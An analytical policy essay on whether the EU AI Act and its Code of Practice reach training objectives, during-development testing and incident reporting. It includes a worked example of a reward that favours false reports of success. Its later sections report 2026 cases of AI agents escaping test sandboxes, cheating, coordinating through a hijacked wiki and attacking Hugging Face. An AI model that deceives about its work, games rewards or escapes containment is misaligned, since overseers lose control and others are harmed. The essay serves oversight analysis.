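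Providers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's leniency about missing information also covers their training-data summaries, which may have gaps if the provider states and justifies them. But this leniency applies only to the AI Act. A songwriter whose lyrics are in an older model can sue now, and the later deadline is no defence.

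## Can the rules reach what a model is trained to do?

A developer could respect every copyright opt-out in Europe and still train its model to flatter users or to report that an unfinished task is done. These behaviors depend largely on what training rewards. Several provisions of the Act and the Code of Practice concern what a model is meant to do or tends to do, but none prescribes a loss function or a reward. Most require the provider to describe its choices or assess their risks.

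### Why a stated goal does not settle behaviour

Pre-training, worked examples, rewards and later fine-tuning all influence how a model behaves. A developer may also write down how it wants the model to behave, but training optimises a score, and a model can score well without behaving as the developer intended.

Suppose a company wants a coding agent that reports its work honestly. During reinforcement learning, a report of success scores 1 and an honest report of failure scores 0.2. An automatic checker catches a share q of the false reports of success, and each one it catches scores −1. When the agent has failed at a task, a false report earns on average

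(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

If the checker catches 30% of false reports, false reports earn 0.4 on average, twice as much as honest ones. Training then pushes the agent towards false reports, even if everyone at the company wanted the opposite. Honest reports earn more only if the checker catches over 40% of false ones.

Repairing such a fault takes more than rewording the goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at proposing repairs for models that behave in unintended ways. The experts had up to eight hours per idea and had to specify the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. A regulator prescribing an objective would have to do the same for a model it had not built.

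### What providers must record, assess and change

Annex XI, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document its key design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The company with the coding agent could truthfully write that the agent is designed to optimise for accurate, helpful and honest work, without revealing the score of 0.2 or the checker's 30%. The AI Office could ask for these figures as part of the design rationale, but the annex does not specify that level of detail. The annex requires only disclosure, so the company may keep the reward as it is.

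The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further for systemic-risk models. Signatories must consider a model's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, a tendency to manipulate or deceive, discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Such tendencies can contribute to the four specified risks that every signatory must assess, which include loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

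The rules on propensities are weaker when a signatory decides which risks are acceptable. The signatory must define risk tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A company could therefore base a tier on how well its model can deceive people and leave out how often the model does so unprompted. The company may continue developing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria that it writes and justifies itself.

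Changes to training appear in the Code mainly as suggestions. Safety mitigations must be appropriate and withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs and limiting who can use it, but a signatory may choose any of these or something else. However, under one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A company might therefore struggle to defend a crude output filter if its competitors had removed the same risk through training.

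| Provision | What the provider must do | Degree of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Record what the model is designed to optimise for, and explain key design choices | Disclosure |
| Code: model report | Describe the training method and how the model should behave, including when it should refuse | Disclosure |
| Code: risk identification | Consider propensities as possible sources of risk | Process |
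| Code: decision to proceed | Continue development only if the risks meet the provider's own criteria | Process |
| Code: security | Check training data for signs of tampering, or achieve the same protection in another way | Process |
| Code: safety mitigations | Make the risks acceptable, by changing the training or by other means | Result, but not specifically in training |
| Article 5 | Keep prohibited systems off the market | Result in the finished system |

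The AI Office can compare the description of intended behaviour with the model's actual behaviour. If a company has written that its model should never deceive users, and tests show that it does, the Office can ask for an explanation.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 bans certain AI systems outright. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), these include systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective or effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes them, or is reasonably likely to cause them, significant harm. The objective here is the purpose of the techniques, which may differ from what training rewarded. Because the effect alone can be enough for the ban to apply, a regulator may not need to examine the training.

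The European Commission's guidelines on the bans allow many commercial objectives. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they treat companion systems designed to increase user engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they do not manipulate or deceive. A company may therefore reward its model for keeping people talking if the resulting product stays within the limits.

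Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines name addictive "reinforcement schedules" as an example of exploiting vulnerable people. The term refers to unpredictable rewards that a product gives its users, not to the reinforcement learning used to train models. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards, exclude prohibited uses in their contracts and establish human oversight. A provider could do much of this without retraining its model.

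### Are filters enough under the 2026 ban?

The ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent comes closer to training. It has been in force since 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

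A provider may not market a system intended to produce the banned material. For other systems, the 2026 amending regulation applies the ban only if two conditions hold. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" must make the banned material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Training can therefore create the need for safeguards, but the provider may be able to add them without changing the training. Recital 12 suggests data cleaning and refusal training but does not require them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and a provider can add both after training.

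Filters may be enough for an image generator that a company runs on its own servers. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

Suppose users try a million times a month to produce banned images and a filter stops 99% of the attempts. The 10,000 images that get through would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to "reliably prevent" such material. A second filter that stopped 99% of those would leave 100, but it would add little if both filters missed the same disguised requests. Refusal training or cleaner data might then be the only workable way to block more images, so the ban would in practice require a change in training.

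How the ban applies to downloadable models depends largely on whether a user can produce the material without "significant technical modification". Deleting a few lines of filter code is probably not significant, so the provider would need to build safeguards into the model's parameters. The ban would be harder to apply to the original provider if a user had to fine-tune the model on thousands of sexual images, which probably is a significant modification. The ban is days old, and authorities have not yet shown which modifications they will treat as significant.

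### A model that deceives its users

Suppose the AI Office tests Alder, the invented Californian model on sale in the EU, on 2,000 tasks that nobody could complete. Alder reports success on 300 of them (15%). The company used the same scoring as for the coding agent above, and the investigators suspect that this caused the false reports.

The cheapest response would be an output filter, a second program that could compare each report with a log of what Alder did and block any that did not match. If it caught 80% of the false reports, 60 would still reach users, or 3% of all the answers. The filter would work less well where there is no log to check, such as when Alder falsely claims to be certain of a fact.

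Changing the reward addresses the suspected cause. If the company raised the score for an honest report of failure from 0.2 to 0.5, an honest report would score higher than a false one, which would still average 0.4. But Alder might learn to give up early, since admitting failure would score half as much as success. It might also keep making the kinds of false report that the checker usually misses.

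Full retraining would cost about $40 million in computing on the earlier assumptions, and would probably reproduce the fault if the company kept the same reward. Retraining makes more sense if the deception comes from the pre-training data and further training cannot remove it.

| Remedy | Could the Commission demand it? | How could it verify the remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Yes, if the legal test for mitigation is met | Test the product with and without the filter |
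| Changed reward | Perhaps, if filters and other measures fail | Inspect the scoring rules and test the new version on unfamiliar tasks |
| Full retraining | Only in an extreme case | Inspect data and computing records, then run the same tests |

The Commission can require mitigation measures when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", as the Future of Life Institute explains. False reports about failed tasks might not meet that test, but deception that helped Alder escape human control probably would. If the test is met, the Commission could reject a filter that does not work. It would have a weaker legal case for dictating a particular reward if a less intrusive remedy were available, because EU measures must be proportionate.

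The Commission could also restrict or withdraw Alder, which would give the company a strong reason to change the training even if not ordered to. Under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding, so a company's promise to change the training reward could become enforceable. The manipulation ban might also apply if the deception caused users significant harm, but a filter that reliably stopped the deception could be enough to comply.

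Verification would be difficult whichever remedy the company chose. Suppose the Office runs 3,000 new tests and finds no deception. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

at 95% confidence, which would mean 10,000 deceptive answers in every 10 million. Even this assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that Alder does not behave differently when it recognises a test. The Code requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, and its example is relevant here: training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify.

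### Should regulators judge only results?

There is a good case against regulating training objectives. Developers usually know more than officials about which rewards produce which behaviour, and a detailed rule about rewards could soon become outdated. Objectives also influence what a model will say, so prescribing them would give a government some control over speech. The lawmakers accepted that even the 2026 ban interferes with freedom of expression, and justified it partly by its narrow scope. On this view, the AI Office should set a limit on deception and let the company decide how to meet it. A recital of the Code supports this flexibility by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

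Tests can miss faults that training has put into a model. Suppose sabotaged training data cause a model to misbehave only when a conversation includes a particular phrase, and that phrase appears in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. An inspector with access to the training data might find the phrase there.

But inspecting training data can fail too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two kinds of training data that implanted false facts in models. Only one kind made a model misaligned, meaning its behaviour departed from what its developers intended. Two automatic screens, which examined the data without running the model, flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any false-fact dataset. They flagged between 75.8% and 99% of examples containing bad medical or risky financial advice, so they could detect openly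 harmful text, but they could not identify which harmless-looking datasets would cause misalignment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic likewise found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

These findings weaken the case for approving training data by content alone, but they do not show that tests of behaviour would have missed the same faults. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) explores a more ambitious inspection, in which an AI system uses sample data and an auditor's report to predict whether training will cause misalignment. Developers could use such forecasts to decide which examples to remove, but a regulator would first need evidence that the forecasts are reliable enough to justify a legal order.

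For now, results are the more practical legal standard, and access to data and rewards is most useful for investigating why a model failed. In Alder's case, the AI Office could use the scoring rules to find the situations where false reports scored highest and test those next. The Annex XI documentation could support that work if the Office obtained the actual scoring rules and the checker's error rates, since a general statement that Alder optimises for honesty would help little.

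## Must developers test for dangers while a model is being developed?

A regulator that judges models by results depends on tests, and developers run most of them. The Act requires companies to evaluate their systemic-risk models but sets no timetable. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to test during training, but these tests can be brief, and each company chooses when to run them and how much risk to accept.

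### Four duties under Article 55

Article 55, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties to those on documentation and copyright. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including those that stem from the model's development
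- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The second duty mentions development, so a company can't limit its assessment to what customers might do with the finished model. But the article sets no date for the first evaluation, no minimum number of tests and no result that would require the company to stop training.

The definition of systemic risk is also narrow. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which excludes dangers that weaker models pose just as much. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. If Alder, the invented Californian model, gave one user dangerous medical advice, that alone would not be a systemic risk, and neither would a failed test that wrecked only the company's own servers in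 California. An accident during development would count if it could have large effects in the EU, for instance if the model escaped and attacked hospitals there.

Providers that don't rely on the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### Testing at points the developer chooses

The Code's procedure, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with a written framework. The company must explain when it will test, how it will decide whether risks are acceptable, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release.

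In the earlier example, the company notified the Commission on 15 March and planned to start training Alder on 1 April. If Alder were its first systemic-risk model, the company would have until 12 April to approve the framework, so it could train Alder for eleven days without an approved framework.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories must assess risks continuously "along the entire model lifecycle". During training, this mainly means running "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points, which signatories can define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's quality rules for full evaluations.

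Two reasonable definitions can produce very different schedules. Alder trains for 90 days and uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 4 × 10²³ a day.

| Trigger | Days on which the company tests | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 14, 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 days |
| At 10²⁴ operations, then at each doubling | 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 40 days |

Both schedules have six tests. If Alder became able to break into well-protected networks on day 41, a good test would reveal this a day later on the first schedule and 39 days later on the second. The company could defend the second by arguing that capability tends to rise with each doubling of compute. The company must justify its choice in the framework, but the Code sets no maximum gap between tests.

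If a result is worrying, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. Otherwise, the Code requires only one full assessment before release. After release, the company must carry out another whenever something materially undermines its earlier conclusions. It must also fully assess its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

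### Protecting an unfinished model

The security rules apply to development more directly, because they expressly cover "unreleased model parameters". A signatory must guard against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It should keep a register of every copy of the parameters, encrypt stored parameters and restrict access to them. It should isolate the model so that it cannot copy itself out of the company's systems.

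A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. It doesn't have to take any of them for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. These rules can change how a company runs its data centres and its tests, but they mostly do not affect the training objective.

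### The full assessment before release

The company first identifies the systemic risks by considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

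For each risk, the developer creates scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the attackers in the scenario being tested and the kinds of tools customers are likely to use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers also need adequate access to the model, which can include a version with few safeguards.

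Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company may go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Outside testing is part of the full assessment, so no outsider has to examine Alder during pre-training. The company also chooses the evaluators, who cannot refuse a certificate as a notified body can. The company can release a model they criticise if it can justify the release.

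After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model do not need the outside evaluation. They must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and have no known differences that would materially increase it. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference even if it never had a full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

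### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Measure 4.2 contains the Code's strongest promise about training. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Each signatory makes that determination for its own models.

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. This requirement can't be a ban on all further training, because one of the suggested safeguards is to train the model to refuse certain requests. A company that found Alder too dangerous on day 42 could presumably pause the main run, work on safeguards and resume once it judged the risks acceptable.

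It is less clear whether a company needs a positive finding at each stage of training. Read strictly, Measure 4.2 doesn't allow development to continue without one. But the Code's timetable requires only one full assessment before release, so a company could argue that light tests with no alarming results are enough until then. The strict reading still fits the wording better.

Under Measure 4.1, the company defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set any tiers itself. In its template for a framework, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a tier for models that can carry out certain cyberattacks autonomously.

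Developers' existing thresholds differ a lot. In the 2025 versions that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind had one threshold for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost, and another for a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A model might pass Anthropic's threshold well before it could replace a whole Google team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks also differ in how often they require tests and how much buffer they leave below a threshold. Some include deleting a dangerous model's parameters, while others include only a pause in development.

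Setting tiers in advance still restrains companies because, CSET argues, it stops them from adjusting their risk tolerance shortly before deciding whether to release a model. Companies can revise their frameworks, but they must record how and why they did so and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

The AI Office could easily object if a company left out one of the four risks, wrote a tier that nobody could measure, relied on outdated tests or lacked outside evaluators without good reason. It would find it harder to argue that a well-drafted tier was too high, because there is no official figure to compare it with. It could still challenge the company's reasoning, since signatories must justify how their tiers keep risks acceptable.

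It could also rely on Article 55 itself. According to the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could therefore follow every step and still breach the Act by leaving a serious risk in place. However, the Institute notes that the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Such a case therefore seems unlikely unless something has gone badly wrong. The AI Office can test a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or when a provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts, according to the European Commission.

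### What outsiders could see of Claude Opus 4.5

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, but does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the signatory immediately explains why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

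Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much of this process outsiders can follow. Anthropic has signed the Code, and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter named an earlier model, Claude 4 Opus, as an example of a model whose developer has systemic-risk duties.

On AI research, outsiders could see the threshold, the result and a warning. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In the system card (the public document on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 could not do this. But Anthropic also thought it "plausible" that models with highly effective scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) were not very far from the threshold.

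That warning bears on two of the Code's requirements. Testers must use scaffolding equivalent to what customers are expected to use, and the safety margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. If better scaffolding might push the model past the risk threshold, the company needs either stronger tests or a wider margin. An outsider could raise this concern using the published statements but would need the detailed results to resolve it.

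| Subject | What the Code requires the company to publish | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The unredacted text |
| Test results | A high-level description, on the same condition | All results relevant to the risks, with samples and scoring methods |
| Reasons for release | No separate explanation | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would fail |
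| Training | Nothing specific | A high-level description of the method and data |
| Use of the model to build others | Nothing specific | Past and expected use |
| Plans for the next six months | Nothing | A high-level description, including the use of other AI models |

Companies may publish more than this, and system cards often contain detailed test results. The last three rows come from Measures 7.1 and 7.3 and give the Office some information about how a company uses AI to develop AI.

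The Office gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are too few to reveal an uncommon fault. If 10% of a model's answers contained signs of deception, the chance of seeing at least one in five samples would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With 50 samples it would be over 99%. The Office can ask for more, but it has to suspect that five are not enough.

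### How developers' written commitments compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

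| Area | Median score | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Several weaknesses concern things the Code now requires. Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, whereas the Code calls for open-ended testing. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies can meet the Code's rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. Only Anthropic had described a similar role in detail.

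The scores measure written promises, and a company may test more or less carefully than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Companies also change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes Zhu traced in existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them. In their own accounts, companies failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes. That figure includes cases where the company mentioned the topic but not what changed or in which direction, and it falls to 30% if such mentions are accepted. By the stricter measure, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

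These results depend heavily on how Zhu classified each change. A Claude model did the first round of classification, including for Anthropic's own documents. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and no other person classified them independently. Weakening a commitment can also be a sensible correction if the old one required a test that turned out to be useless.

Still, the study exposes a gap in the Code, which requires signatories to describe how and why they updated a framework but not to list every changed commitment. The AI Office can compare the full texts itself, but outsiders often can't. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company published an itemised list of changes but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

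### Is this supervised self-regulation?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act leaves developers to define the risks they create. Because developers have most of the expertise, they may concentrate on dangers they can measure and neglect the rest. They also took part in drafting the Code, and Carey worries that the result may be self-regulation "under the guise of compliance". He cites a draft of the Code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to a list for possible consideration.

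Carey was writing about drafts, but the same criticism applies to the final Code. A company must consider fundamental rights when it looks for risks, but they are not among the four subjects it must always assess. If it concluded that its model posed no systemic risk to rights, it would not have to set a tier for them.

Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write fixed limits. The Code describes finding the best methods as an "evolving challenge". An example from Carey also supports them. The EU once set rules on the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned the policy because catching the larger fish left a poorer genetic stock. An official limit on a model's hacking ability could similarly go wrong if the test behind it became outdated.

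The scores from Stelling and colleagues support this defence only in part. The best existing commitments on analysing risks have a combined score of 39%, which suggests that the methods are immature. Immature methods don't excuse the low scores on governance, where the best commitments together reach 75% but the median company scores 20%. Companies already know how to appoint an independent risk officer or involve internal auditors, and regulators could require both without settling any scientific question. The EU could also set a maximum interval between tests during training and let developers choose the tests.

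Letting developers set the limits also makes the supervisor's expertise more important, since officials have to judge each company's reasoning. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, its safety chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also recommended a review about every two years, when the Commission could turn tests that have proved reliable into common minimum requirements.

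## What happened when models broke out of internal tests in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that their AI models had escaped controlled settings during training or testing and entered other organisations' systems. At least one of the models was never meant for sale. The Commission now has to decide whether a law about products covers accidents during development.

### What the companies disclosed

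In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Its operators turned away new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only in September, after independent researchers published their findings. It said the agents had used the site to reach the internet for "harmless tasks". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers also said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

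In the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a disused German-language wiki. They used it for two months to pass messages to each other and left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, once again after outside researchers had found it.

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release with reinforcement learning. Agents in those training runs got around their restrictions, reached the internet and left messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the managers who handled a resulting outage in early July did not understand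 its significance, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs.

These evaluations measured how well models can attack software, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to see the models' full ability. From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages again, and within days many were looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

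METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any cuts that matter to METR's conclusions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or check OpenAI's own report, so the evidence on how training contributed comes from OpenAI.

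OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. Training had then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the evaluation. Impossible tasks added to the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

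This resembles the hypothetical coding agent that scored higher for falsely reporting success than for admitting failure. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of scoring that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Part of the fault was therefore in the training objective, which the Act mainly requires providers to describe.

By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed login details, which Google said it had treated as part of the test.

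### When must a company report an incident?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

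Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

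Hacking a company would qualify only if it had one of the listed effects, such as serious damage to the company's property. A near miss would not qualify.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, deals with hacking more directly. It gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. If the five days run from when a company learns of its model's role, the Hugging Face report was due by 25 July.

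OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not formally reported the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since Hugging Face appeared to be the worst of its known cases.

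News accounts conflict on whether the German wiki episode was reported to the Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets mention the Commission's warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so they may have understood the same remarks differently. The episode caused no known measurable harm, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

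In a post on X in early September, OpenAI attributed part of the problem to the fact that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026). Later that month it disclosed more cases and announced an internal framework for faster reporting. The EU duty matters beyond Europe because no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

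*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The July test involved both an internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) described as OpenAI's latest publicly available model. If the same attack had involved only the internal model, OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report because that model had never been on the market. An escape that did no serious damage could also go unreported, even if it revealed the same dangerous behaviour.

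The duty also depends on the company noticing the incident. Outsiders discovered the wiki messages and exposed the RubyGems case. A shorter deadline would not have helped the AI Office learn of either incident before OpenAI knew about it.

### The Commission's response

On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, senior officials said AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was taking a sharper tone, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioning that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available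 in the EU.

A week later, the Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. Alignment techniques include training that shapes a model's behaviour, so officials were discussing how companies train their models, but they did not order any changes.

On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on models escaping human control, according to the European Commission. The panel also discussed how well humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In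 a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said they also covered external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She did not name any companies.

On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about how the companies contain and test their models. The reported investigation does not include Google.

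The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced any proceedings.

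Opening proceedings would not by itself mean that either company had broken the law. The rules on proceedings, in force since 10 August, give a company access to the case file and let it respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Exempt research or failed risk assessment?

The companies can rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. They can argue that lawmakers meant to exclude research models that never left the company, and that the damage to Hugging Face is a matter for other laws. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model its developer is still testing. The exclusion does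 not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it does not apply to an accidental escape.

A developer could add that the Code encourages this kind of test, because signatories must try to bring out a model's full abilities. If a company risks a fine whenever such a test goes wrong, it may test less. The Commission could reply that a more dangerous test needs stronger isolation and closer monitoring, and that the Code requires signatories to protect unreleased models too.

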